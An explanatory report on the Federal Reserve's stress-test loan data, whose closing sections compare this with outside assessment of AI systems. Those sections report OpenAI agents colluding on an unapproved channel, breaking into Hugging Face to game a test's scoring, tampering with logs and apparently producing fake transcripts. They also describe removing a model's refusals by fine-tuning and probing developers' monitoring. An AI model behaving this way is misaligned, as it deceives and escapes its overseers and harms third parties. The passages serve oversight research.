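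An edit check on the range of permitted values can miss a serious error, such as a loan-to-value ratio of 95 percent typed as 59 percent, because both values are permitted. If the lender could recover only $63.90 from a $100 house in a recession, it would lose about a third of the debt at the true ratio and nothing at the recorded one. The Fed could catch this mistake by comparing the ratio with the loan amount and the property value. That comparison would not reveal an inflated property value.

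### Reconciliation with the FR Y-9C

Banks also reconcile their loan records with the FR Y-9C, the holding company's financial statements. The quarterly FR Y-14 report has a table for this purpose, and each corporate loan record shows which FR Y-9C line the loan belongs to.

A bank's individual loan records do not have to add up to the total on its FR Y-9C. Suppose a bank has $40 billion of corporate loans on the FR Y-9C and $38.5 billion in its loan records. Banks do not report corporate loans below $1 million individually, so small loans may account for the $1.5 billion gap. If small loans come to only $500 million, though, another $1 billion of loans is missing from the records.

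Reconciliation works well for finding omitted or duplicated loans, but it cannot detect a wrong credit score or risk rating, because neither changes the balance. It also misses an error if the bank uses the same wrong figure in both reports.

The FR Y-14 instructions wrongly tell banks that the unpaid principal they report on home equity loans should equal the book value in their regulatory filings. A borrower may still owe $60,000 on a loan that the bank has written down to $45,000. If the bank reports $45,000, it understates the debt by a quarter. The Fed had indicated in an answer to a bank that it would remove this instruction. A commenter on the 2024 proposal pointed out that it was still there, and in November 2025 the Fed proposed to delete it.

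In 2013, the bank groups also asked for more time between the two reports. Most quarterly schedules are now due seven days after the FR Y-9C. A bank that finds a mistake in its financial statements near the FR Y-9C deadline has about a week to trace it through its loan records.

### Questions to the Fed

Banks can use an online question system to ask the Fed how to interpret an instruction. By May 2026 the Fed had answered 76 of the 89 questions in its backlog and sent three back to the banks for clarification. Questions about edit checks go instead to an analyst at the bank's regional Reserve Bank.

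The delays are an old problem. Before the 2016 notice, commenters asked for a searchable archive, live updates on each question and a fixed schedule for replies. The Fed answered that its newly introduced system would help make response times more consistent. In 2024, commenters were still asking for faster replies and a way to give urgent questions priority. In May 2026, the Fed promised to improve its response times but made no other changes to the process. A bank with an urgent question can send an email after submitting it.

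The Fed's answers to banks' questions do not always clear up the reporting instructions. One bank noticed that it had to exclude certain changes in capital caused by paying employees in shares from its quarterly report but include them in its annual one, and asked whether the difference was deliberate. The Fed replied in November 2020 that the bank should complete both reports as the instructions described. The bank then knew what to file, but not whether the Fed wanted two different figures or had forgotten to update one set of instructions.

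The Fed publishes many of its answers, so other banks can use them too. In January 2023 it confirmed that banks should report the lien status of a corporate or commercial property loan as of the report date. Lien status is the lender's place in line for the collateral. A lender that was second when it made the loan moves up to first if the borrower pays off the earlier loan, so a bank that reported the original position could make the loan look riskier than it is.

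### When a bank must resubmit

If the Fed finds errors, it asks the bank to resubmit the data. A bank that finds an error itself must judge how serious it is. In its answer about unchecked operational losses, the Fed told the bank to resubmit the quarter's data if the problem was material, and otherwise to correct it in the next submission.

The Fed needs a fixed set of data to run its models, so it generally uses what banks filed by the normal deadlines, though it will consider revisions. Banks' capital plans are due on April 5, and once seven weeks have passed, on May 24, the Fed uses revised data only at its discretion. If a bank discovers on June 1 that it has overstated the risk of its mortgages, its capital requirement may still be based on figures that both it and the Fed know are wrong.

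A cutoff also limits selective corrections, which can make projected losses less accurate. Suppose a bank's records contain two errors, one that adds $300 million to its projected losses and one that subtracts $300 million. The errors cancel out, but the bank has a stronger reason to look for the first because it raises the bank's capital requirement. If the bank corrects only that error, its projected losses will be $300 million too low.

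### Attestation

The Fed introduced attestation in January 2016, partly to make senior managers responsible for finding errors in either direction. It applied to the firms under the Large Institution Supervision Coordinating Committee, the Fed's program for supervising the largest and most complex companies. The requirement took effect in stages:

| Reports | What the firm attests to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2016 | Its internal controls over the reports for that date work |
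| January 31, 2017, and after | The data follow the instructions and are materially correct, to the best of its knowledge |
| December 31, 2017, and each year after | Its internal controls worked for reports filed throughout the year |

From January 2017, firms also had to agree to report material errors and weaknesses in their controls as they found them.

The Fed had wanted to start in June 2016. Banks replied that they could not build and test the controls in time, and one commenter cited a consulting firm's estimate that this would take 15 months. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 already required publicly traded US companies to test their controls over financial reporting, but a commenter argued that the FR Y-14 was so much more detailed that most firms could not extend those controls to it. If that was true, some of the largest banks had been supplying data for five years without controls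 good enough for an executive to vouch for the data.

The final form was softer than the proposal in two respects. The chief financial officer attests that senior management is responsible for the controls, instead of taking responsibility alone. The Fed also added wording reflecting that it did not expect to penalize a firm for a mistake if the firm had tried in good faith to interpret the instructions or had asked for help. That protection is reasonable given how slowly the Fed has answered questions, but it also means that attestation does little about errors caused by unclear instructions.

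The Fed declined to define a material error and told each firm to write its own policy. If two banks of the same size each make an error that lowers projected losses by $250 million, a bank that treats anything above $100 million as material has to report it, but a bank with a $500 million threshold does not. For errors that change the stress test result, a common threshold would be easy to state, such as 0.05 percentage points of a bank's capital ratio. Setting one for fields that supervisors use only for monitoring would be harder.

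The Fed now estimates that eight firms complete the attestation each year. The other 27 filers are also responsible for the accuracy of their data, but their executives do not have to sign the attestation. Many of these filers are smaller, though a wrong record affects a $150 billion company's capital requirement as directly as a larger bank's.

### What the Fed does with missing or unusable data

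When a resubmission does not fix the problem, the Fed makes an assumption that is usually unfavorable to the bank. If a field is missing or wrong but the model can still run, the Fed fills the gap with a conservative value based on what all banks have reported, such as the 10th or 90th percentile. If the data are too poor to model a whole portfolio, the Fed uses a high loss rate. The 2025 methodology gives the example of the 90th percentile of the rates projected for other banks. For revenue, the equivalent is the 10th percentile.

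The Stress Testing Policy Statement, as it stood in August 2026 before the Fed finalized its new stress test rules, was slightly more flexible. It said the Fed "may assign a conservative rate" to a portfolio it cannot model. It again gave the 90th percentile only as an example, so the Fed could choose another rate.

Suppose the Fed's model would project a 5 percent loss on a bank's $2 billion portfolio, but the bank's records are unusable. If the 90th percentile loss rate is 9 percent, the projected loss rises from $100 million to $180 million. If the bank has $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, the extra $80 million lowers its projected capital ratio by at most 0.08 percentage points. The effect would be larger if several portfolios had the same problem.

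The best argument for this treatment is that a milder one would reward banks for submitting unusable data on risky portfolios. If the Fed used the median rate of 5 percent, a bank whose portfolio would lose 8 percent could cut its projected losses by $60 million by doing so. A high rate removes that incentive for most banks and gives them a reason to fix their systems. The Fed also argues that the policy is simple and treats all banks with deficient data alike.

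But the extra $80 million reflects gaps in the bank's records. A blank field does not make a borrower more likely to default, yet an investor who compares the bank's published losses with a competitor's may conclude that the bank made riskier loans. Poor records can be a sign of poor risk management, since a bank that does not know how much its borrowers owe will struggle to limit their debts. That is a reason to examine the bank more closely, but it does not show that 9 percent is the right loss rate.

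The policy can also fail to be conservative. If the portfolio would lose 12 percent, assigning it a 9 percent loss rate reduces the projected loss by $60 million. Likewise, a bank with a mortgage at a loan-to-value ratio of 97 percent benefits from leaving the ratio blank if the Fed would fill in 90 percent. The bank would be breaking the reporting rules, and examiners might notice a pattern. Still, the 90th percentile is least conservative for the riskiest loans, which are the ones the Fed most needs data on.

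On balance, the penalty is defensible as a temporary measure, because a bank can end it by repairing its records. The case for it would be stronger if the Fed published how much of each bank's projected loss came from these substitutions, so that readers could separate the estimate of risk from the penalty for poor data.

The Fed is more lenient with portfolios below the materiality threshold. A bank may choose whether to report these in detail, and if it doesn't, the Fed applies the median loss rate of the banks with material portfolios. This spares banks some work, but it also lets them choose whichever rate they expect to be lower. If the median is 5 percent, a bank that expects the Fed's model to give its $1 billion portfolio a rate of 3 percent can cut its projected losses by $20 million by reporting the details, and a bank that expects 7 percent can cut them by the same amount by not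 reporting. If banks choose on this basis, the Fed will underestimate the total losses on small portfolios.

These assumptions apply only to data problems the Fed can detect. A missing loan-to-value ratio raises the bank's projected loss, but if the bank reports a wrong but plausible ratio that makes the loan look safer, the projected loss falls.

### Errors that became public

In the best-known error in stress test data, Bank of America miscalculated its own regulatory capital. The bank told the Fed in April 2014 that it had overstated its capital by about $4 billion because of a mistake in accounting for notes issued by Merrill Lynch, the investment bank it bought in 2009. The Fed announced that the bank had also submitted the incorrect data for that year's stress test. It required a new capital plan and made the bank suspend its planned increases in dividends and share buybacks. The Fed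 accepted the revised plan in August.

The bank found this error itself, about a month after the Fed cleared its original plan. Better loan records would not have helped, because the mistake was in the projection's starting capital figure. Comparing the stress test data with the bank's financial reports would not have revealed it either if both contained the same wrong number.

Citigroup's problems were broader and lasted longer. In October 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, fined Citigroup's main bank $400 million over weaknesses in its risk management, data governance and internal controls. The Fed issued its own order to the parent company the same day. In July 2024 the two agencies imposed another $136 million in penalties because the company had made too little progress, including on data quality. These actions covered data management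 across the whole company, so they do not show how many of its FR Y-14 values were wrong. Still, one of the largest filers had serious data problems almost four years after regulators ordered it to fix them, even though it had to attest to its data.

Outside reviewers have looked more closely at the Fed's models than at the banks' data, though even a well-validated model can give the wrong answer if a bank reports the wrong loan-to-value ratio. In 2015 the Fed's inspector general examined how the Fed validates its models and recommended improvements in staffing, the inventory of models and communication with management. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, made five recommendations about managing the risk of errors in the models. The Fed says it carried out all of these recommendations and that both offices closed them.

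The Fed could publish the share of values that banks later correct, and the effect of those corrections on projected losses, without revealing any bank's records. To estimate the errors that nobody finds, examiners could compare a random sample of loan records with the signed loan documents and publish the combined results for all banks. If they checked 2,000 loans and found 60 with a wrong value in an important field, the estimated error rate would be 3 percent, with a margin of error of less than 1 percentage point. The Fed could then rerun its models on the corrected sample to see whether the errors changed the projected losses.

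### What common identifiers could fix

Congress passed the Financial Data Transparency Act in 2022 to make data from different financial regulators easier to combine. The Federal Register (2026) published the resulting joint rule on June 25, in which the Fed and eight other agencies set common data standards. These include:

| Standard | What it identifies | Confusion it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
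| Legal Entity Identifier | Companies and other organizations | Two banks list the same borrower under different names |
| Unique Product Identifier | Types of swaps | Banks describe the same kind of contract differently |
| ISO 8601 | Dates | 03/04/2026 could mean March 4 or April 3 |
| ISO 4217 | Currencies | "Dollars" could be US or Canadian |

The Legal Entity Identifier would probably help the FR Y-14 most. To compare two banks' ratings of a borrower, or add up what several banks have lent to companies with the same owner, the Fed has to know that the records refer to the same organization. Names are unreliable because banks may abbreviate or spell them differently, and subsidiaries can have similar names. The May 2026 revision will already require banks to provide the identifier for financial sponsors.

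The agencies dropped a proposed identifier for individual financial instruments. They kept a code that classifies instruments by type, but it cannot show whether two banks own the same bond. The Legal Entity Identifier will not help with household loans, because people do not have one. For mortgages, the Fed will still need addresses to link two loans on the same house.

The joint rule also favors file formats in which a computer can read the definition of each field. Banks have complained that loss rates and ZIP codes are formatted differently across FR Y-14 schedules. A loss of 40 percent might appear as 40 in one file and 0.4 in another. A shared format could prevent such errors and automate more edit checks. It could not supply a covenant that the bank never entered or correct an inflated property value, and the Fed would still have to decide what "no gains from netting" means.

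The rule took effect on October 1, 2026, but it does not change any report by itself. The Fed must first adopt standards for its own collections, and the law requires those standards to take effect within two years of the joint rule. The Fed may adapt the common standards or leave out any it considers impractical, so the benefit to the FR Y-14 depends on what it decides.

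## Who may see the data and who can check the supervisor

The Fed does not publish any of the data it collects through the FR Y-14. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency, but the Fed expects two of the act's exemptions to cover this data. Exemption 4 protects commercial or financial information that the owner keeps private and gave to the government under an assurance of privacy. Exemption 8 protects records related to the condition reports that regulators use to supervise banks.

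Exemption 8 gives the FR Y-14 broader protection than Exemption 4 because it depends on the purpose of the record rather than on what the bank does with the information. Exemption 4 would not cover a figure the bank had already put in its annual report.

Outsiders can see each bank's loan totals in the FR Y-9C, and each June the Fed publishes the bank's projected losses, revenue and capital ratios. They can't see the loan records that make up those totals and that the Fed uses to make its projections.

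### Who works with the records

Fed staff use the records for the stress test, supervision and research. The Fed's regulations let it share confidential supervisory information with other federal and state bank regulators. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, has used FR Y-14 card data in its reports on the credit card market.

University researchers have usually gotten access to the data by writing papers with economists at the Fed. These papers include averages and statistical results but not the data on individual loans, so another team can't repeat the calculations without the same access. An outside economist who suspects an error in the Fed's models may then need a co-author at the Fed to check.

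### Why the Fed keeps the data confidential

The first reason is to protect borrowers. Removing names from the data would not be enough, because each mortgage record would still show the loan amount, the date and the property's location. Many US counties let the public search recorded mortgages, which list the same facts with the borrower's name. Someone who matched the two could learn a household's credit score and whether it had missed payments.

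The Fed also limits what its own staff receive. The corporate loan schedule masks information about individuals, and in May 2026 the Fed extended this masking to people who count as financial sponsors.

Supervisors also want banks to report candidly. If a bank expects a fund to default, it should lower its internal rating of the fund. If the rating were public, other lenders might stop lending to the fund and cause the default. That risk would give the bank a reason to delay the downgrade, and the Fed would receive worse data.

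This argument is stronger for judgments, such as ratings and forecasts, than for facts, such as a loan balance. It also weakens with time, since a company's rating from ten years ago is unlikely to start a run on the company today. Confidentiality does not guarantee candor either. Banks with little capital tended to report lower default probabilities even though only supervisors would see them.

One commenter on the 2024 proposal asked the Fed to publish the new data on lending to nondepository financial institutions to support financial stability. Another worried about giving the Fed some of these data at all, because figures on a fund's short-term and long-term debt might reveal what the fund was doing. The Fed replied that the FR Y-14 is confidential and that it did not expect to disclose information about an individual institution's activities.

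That answer still allows a compromise. The Fed could publish how much large banks have lent to each type of fund, and how much short-term debt those funds have in total, without identifying any of them, but it did not say whether it would.

Some of this information is already public. Since March 2026, holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets have reported these loans in five categories on the FR Y-9C. A reader can see how much a bank has lent in each category, but not who borrowed or on what terms. The Fed received two letters about that change, from a banking trade association and a public interest law firm (Federal Reserve, 2025). One letter asked for the loans' interest rates, collateral, maturity dates and purpose. The Fed listed the request among recommendations for future consideration.

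### The banks' objection to secret models

Banks can see their own loan records, so their complaint was about the models. A bank that wants to buy a $10 billion portfolio of credit card loans needs to know how much capital the portfolio will require. If the Fed's model projects a loss of 20 percent instead of 15 percent, the bank's projected losses will be $500 million higher. Without the model's equations, the bank might not learn this until the first stress test after the purchase.

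The banks also made a legal argument based on the Administrative Procedure Act, which generally requires a federal agency to publish a proposed rule and consider comments before the rule takes effect. Since 2020 the Fed's models have helped set a binding capital requirement, but the Fed had not put the models' equations through that process. In SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter Stress Test NPR* (2026), a group of financial trade associations called public feedback on the stress test critical to the Fed's compliance with the act.

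On December 23, 2024, the Fed announced that it would propose to publish its models and take comments on them. Bank trade groups sued the Fed the same month. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, later said that the Fed had committed to more transparency to try to avoid litigation, according to RegReport's *Fed opens stress tests to public comment, citing need for transparency* (2025). She also argued that the change would promote due process.

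Banks could already get some errors corrected without seeing the equations. On September 30, 2025, the Fed's board voted unanimously to lower Morgan Stanley's stress capital buffer after finding that projected losses on one group of its loans were too high. A bank whose losses are overestimated knows its own loans, sees its own result and has a strong reason to complain. American Banker's *Fed lowers Morgan Stanley's stress capital requirement* reported that Fed governor Michael Barr said he looked forward to the board using the same power when requirements are too low.

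### What the Fed has published

The Fed opened its models in stages:

| Date | What the Fed published or promised | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Fuller model descriptions, key variables and hypothetical loan portfolios | A rough estimate of how a model treats a type of loan |
| October 2025 | Equations, variables, coefficients, assumptions and limitations | A calculation for any loan whose details the reader has |
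| September 2026 | A yearly chance to comment on scenarios and material model changes | An objection before the Fed uses them |

The hypothetical portfolios are sets of made-up loans with the loss rates that the Fed's models project for them. If the Fed projects a 10 percent loss on one set of card accounts and 20 percent on another with lower credit scores and higher balances, a bank can see that the second type of lending will need more capital. But it cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the scores and how much from the balances. The bank can work that out from the coefficients published in 2025, which give the weight of each variable in the equation.

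Aiken and colleagues wrote that the 2025 documents would also explain why the Fed chose each model and which alternatives it had considered. Comments were due by January 22, 2026. The Fed also asked whether it should write the models into its regulations. That would give banks more certainty, but the Fed would probably have to amend a regulation whenever it wanted to change an equation.

According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025), the Fed proposed that in later years it would publish its scenarios by October 15, take comments for at least 30 days and issue the final versions by February 15. It would also publish full model documentation by May 15 and answer comments on a material model change before using the change in a test.

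The final rule, which the board passed 6–1 on September 30, 2026, required yearly comment. Barr cast the only vote against it, warning that the changes would significantly weaken the test and make banks less resilient. Bowman replied, in effect, that transparency would keep the test strong and that the public could be more confident that capital requirements reflected banks' risks.

The Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association, two of the main bank trade groups, welcomed the rule. 鲍 reported that Christopher Appel, a former Fed official at Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, would rather the Fed stopped using the test to set capital requirements and used it to find weaknesses, challenge banks' assumptions and make them fix problems.

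Appel's proposal would remove much of the banks' case for seeing the models, because a secret model would no longer determine how much capital they need. But the Fed would need another way to set that part of the requirement. If it went back to a fixed 2.5 percent buffer for every bank, that part would be no higher for a bank with risky loans than for a bank with safe ones.

### What banks and outsiders can now check

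A bank has its own loan records and now has the Fed's equations, so it can rerun much of the calculation. If its result differs from the Fed's, it can look for the loan type or variable that explains the gap. It can't rerun all of it, because some of the models use outside vendors' products and the Fed fills missing fields with values based on other banks' data.

A bank also cannot fully check the coefficients, because the Fed estimates them from many lenders' loans and each bank sees only its own. A bank might find that its customers with a credit score of 700 default half as often as the model projects. It would need the other banks' records to tell whether the model is wrong or its own customers are unusually reliable.

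Outsiders can check less. Academics can now read the mortgage equation and object that it treats some borrowers strangely, which was hard to do when the Fed published only a list of key variables. But they can't calculate a bank's total loss without knowing how many loans of each kind the bank has.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac publish performance records for millions of mortgages, which a researcher could use to test whether the Fed's equation predicts defaults on similar loans. No comparable public records exist for the private companies whose bank-assigned ratings matter so much in the corporate model.

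Secrecy has also made it harder to comment on the forms. In 2024 the Fed proposed an instruction on netting that it said would settle two questions from banks. A commenter pointed out that the Fed had never published one of the questions, so nobody else could judge whether the instruction answered it. The Fed published the question's content that September, after the comment period had closed.

### How banks could exploit a published model

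The main concern in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025) is that banks will move into assets whose risks the models underestimate. For example, the Fed's model might project a 5 percent loss on each of two types of business loan, when the first would lose 3 percent and the second 7 percent. For a bank with $5 billion of each, the errors cancel and the projected loss of $500 million is correct. Once the bank knows the model's equation, it can move all $10 billion into the second type, which probably pays more interest. The Fed would still project a loss of $500 million, but the bank would lose $700 million.

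If ten banks did the same, the projections would be $2 billion too low in total. All ten would also hold the same kind of loan, so a single shock could hurt them all at once. Barr argued that publication might encourage such concentration.

Barr also expects banks to make their balance sheets look safer around the test date, or to buy hedges that they could not keep in a real crisis. The proposed calendar would prevent a bank from rearranging its loans after seeing that year's scenario, because the Fed would use banks' positions on September 30 and publish its draft scenarios about two weeks later. But the bank would still know the models, and it could guess much of the scenario because the Fed also proposed publishing guides for seven more economic variables.

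Banks may also neglect their own risk models. If the Fed's figure determines a bank's capital requirement, the bank may gain more from predicting that figure than from improving its own estimate. Barr and others call the result a model monoculture. The largest banks also have to run their own stress tests, which become less useful as a second opinion if the banks copy the Fed's equations.

Aiken and colleagues conceded that publishing the models could contribute to a model monoculture, and warned that it could delay model changes while risks built up in areas the test treated mildly. They still expected public comments to improve the models and investors to be better able to judge a bank's risks. Barr objected that the Fed had acknowledged that gaming would increase but had not tried to estimate how much this would lower capital requirements.

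Nobody has yet measured how much banks change their portfolios in response to the 2025 documents. The German and US studies of banks' own default estimates give good reason to expect some response, since those estimates tended to fall when a lower estimate reduced a bank's required capital. But banks cannot set the Fed's coefficients the way they set their own estimates. To exploit a published model, they have to change their lending or hedging, which is slower and can cost them money.

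### Whether public comment will make the models stale

Under the new process, the Fed may be slow to fix a model it knows is wrong. If it discovered in January 2027 that its corporate model missed losses on loans to private credit funds, it might publish a correction that May, and the correction would first affect the 2028 test. With two-year averaging, the first capital requirement to reflect the correction would include only half its effect.

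In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, Barr (2026) argued that the delays had already begun. He dissented from the February decision to freeze the buffers. For a bank last tested in 2025, the buffer still depends on loans it held at the end of 2024. This might be a one-time delay from moving to the new system, because the Fed had to put all its models out for comment at once. In later years it will need comments only on material changes.

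The proposed definition of a model change covers new models and conceptual changes to existing ones, so the Fed could apparently re-estimate an old equation with new data without asking for comments first. The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had a fully disclosed model but never re-estimated it. The Fed can avoid that mistake under the new rule, but it needs enough staff to re-estimate its models while also answering comments every year, and Barr doubted that it had enough.

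### Errors that favor the banks

The banks' fairness argument is a good one, and publication gives them a real check on the Fed. The new system's weakness is that the people best able to check the models mostly benefit from reporting one kind of error. A bank will write to the Fed if it finds an equation that overstates its losses, but if the equation understates them, the bank can say nothing and lend more. Barr called this a "one-way ratchet" on capital requirements.

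He saw signs of it in the October 2025 proposals, before any comments had arrived. He estimated that the proposed credit, market and operational risk models would have raised banks' projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 test. He doubted that the new revenue models would keep offsetting most of that increase, because some of them would rely on the banks' own projections.

Returning to secret models would not solve this problem. Banks hurt by an error could still complain about their results, as Morgan Stanley did, but outsiders could no longer criticize the equations. As Barr noted, the Fed also cannot take back the models it has already published, and they will stop being useful to banks only when it changes them substantially.

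A better remedy would be to give more of the evidence to people who do not work for banks. The Fed could let independent researchers use the records on its own computers, with Fed staff checking that nothing the researchers took away identified a borrower or a bank. It should not require a Fed co-author, and it should let the researchers publish results that embarrass it.

The Fed could also publish how well each model predicts defaults for groups of loans. It would put the actual unemployment rate and house prices for a past year into the model, then compare the projected default rate with the actual one. If the model projected that 4 percent of card borrowers with credit scores between 660 and 700 would default, and 6 percent did, anyone could see that it had underestimated defaults in that group. The Fed would have to combine or leave out groups in which one bank held most of the loans,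 but for large markets such as credit cards and mortgages it could publish the comparison without exposing anyone's account.

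## What outside assessors of AI systems can see today

The law requires banks to send the Fed their loan records, but the companies that build the most capable AI systems mostly decide what outside assessors may see, and often what those assessors may publish. The assessors include government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and private groups, such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews developers' claims about the models' risks.

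### Six kinds of access

An AI model's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model and alter it. The developer also holds records not contained in the weights, such as training data, test results and logs. Logs record the requests a system received, what it did and how people used it.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access, where an assessor can only query a system, from white-box access, where the assessor can also inspect its weights and internal workings. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) examines which kinds of research need more than queries. It favors structured access, where researchers use a system under agreed technical and legal limits without getting a copy of it.

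| Access | What an assessor can establish | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Published reports | What the developer claims and whether its reasoning holds up | Evidence the developer left out |
| Black-box queries | How the public version behaves in tests | Rare failures, and abilities that safeguards block |
| Queries with safeguards off | What the model can do when nothing blocks it | How well the safeguards work |
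| Fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) | Whether a little training brings out hidden abilities | Why the model behaves as it does |
| White-box access to weights | How the model arrives at its answers, and flaws that queries miss | How the developer trained it and how people use it |
| Logs, training records, usage data and staff | What happened inside the company and in real use | Anything the developer withheld or never recorded |

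With only a published report, an outsider can check the developer's reasoning but not much of its evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. Its evidence included a survey of how its staff used the models. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but thought Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The survey's sample was too small to show much about the overall risk, and Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR based its view partly on later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

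Assessors can test a model themselves by querying it, but they can easily miss rare failures. If a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 uses, an assessor who tries it 1,000 times has only about a 10 percent chance of seeing this happen. If customers use the model 10 million times a day, it will happen about 1,000 times a day. The developer could find those cases in its logs, but the assessor might reasonably have reported that the model passed.

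Assessors often have little time as well. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had 10 business days to query it and read the reasoning it wrote out as it worked. METR ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that the abilities models use in AI research are also getting harder to measure. Once a model can solve nearly every task in a test, the test can't show how much better the next model is.

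If a model declines to attack a test network, the assessor also can't tell whether it was unable to or whether a safeguard stopped it. The assessor can find out by switching the safeguards off. Some refusals come from the model's own training, and fine-tuning can remove those too. If a model refuses 99 of 100 dangerous requests, but only 5 after an assessor fine-tunes it on a few hundred examples, it already had the ability, and anyone else who could fine-tune it could bring that ability out.

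An assessor who has a model's weights can calculate which changes to a request would push the model hardest toward a forbidden answer, instead of guessing. Casper and colleagues argued that such methods find failures that queries miss. Developers are reluctant to hand over the weights because a thief who copied them would have the whole model. As a compromise, developers can keep the weights on their own computers and let assessors run these calculations remotely. Some developers publish their weights, so anyone can study those models this way. However, the weights do not show who uses a model or for what.

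The last kind of access is closest to what the Fed gets through the FR Y-14, because it covers what has actually happened rather than what happens in a test.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors might produce dangerous abilities before it or anyone else is ready. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that Anthropic had invited METR in.

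METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and use of AI. Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR could therefore see those models' scores but could not check them by running its own tests.

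METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Outsiders can examine only one part of the evidence, an index that combines results from many benchmarks. If the index had been rising by 10 points a year before October 2025, METR's main estimate implies that it has risen by about 19 points a year since.

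That estimate depends heavily on the method. With other reasonable choices, METR got ratios from 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, it got 1.4. So the index alone is weak support for a doubling. METR also relied on other internal evidence, most of which the public cannot see.

The internal data still mattered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), noted that the public models' scores alone could be read as a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Scores from newer models that Anthropic had not released made a lasting acceleration look more likely.

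METR could also compare the public and private versions of an Anthropic risk report. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa describes the private version as less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above 2 plausible. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

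The public wording was true, since 1.97 is below 2, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5. Only someone with the private version could tell how close the figure was to 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

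Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, state that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the kinds of important evidence it could not discuss. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

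Anthropic's reason is plausible. A detailed account of how a company doubled its pace might help its competitors do the same, and a faster race could be dangerous in itself. But Anthropic also had an interest in what readers learned, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. The Fed also keeps banks' loan records confidential, but the Fed, not the banks, decides what to publish about its results.

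Readers could still draw some conclusions from what remained. Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee who had not worked on the assessment or seen the full version, compared the public text with Anthropic's safety policy. The policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. She concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) that Anthropic had already crossed it. On November 10 the company said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, though it based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

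### Records of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line.) According to the technology news site The Decoder, OpenAI first reported that its agents broke in to steal the solutions to a benchmark.

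OpenAI then let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, examine the agents' behavior at its offices. They spent a total of six days there, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reproduces the opening of METR's report. They focused on the period from July 7 to 13.

The records let the investigators establish the scale of the incident. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board that OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 took part in the attack. The investigators also revised the explanation of the motive, finding that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could get a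 high score without doing the task. Greenblatt, who took part in the investigation, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents had worked together on this for days and had also tried to tamper with logs.

How to prevent another incident depends on why the agents acted as they did. If they were only trying to get the answers, protecting the answers better might be enough. But agents that look for any way to influence their score may find another, so the developer may have to change how it trains and tests them. An assessor who could only query the model afterward would have struggled to distinguish these explanations and had little chance of discovering that hundreds of agents had cooperated.

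But 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined were fake. A fake transcript is like a wrong but plausible value in a bank's loan records, but it poses an added difficulty because the system under investigation may have produced it. A log is good evidence only if the agent can't write to it, or if the investigator can compare it with a separate record, such as network traffic.

METR has therefore also tested the systems that developers use to monitor their agents. One of its employees spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's monitoring, and METR later did similar work at OpenAI with Redwood Research. Both efforts revealed new weaknesses. In October, METR argued that companies should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as other security-critical systems.

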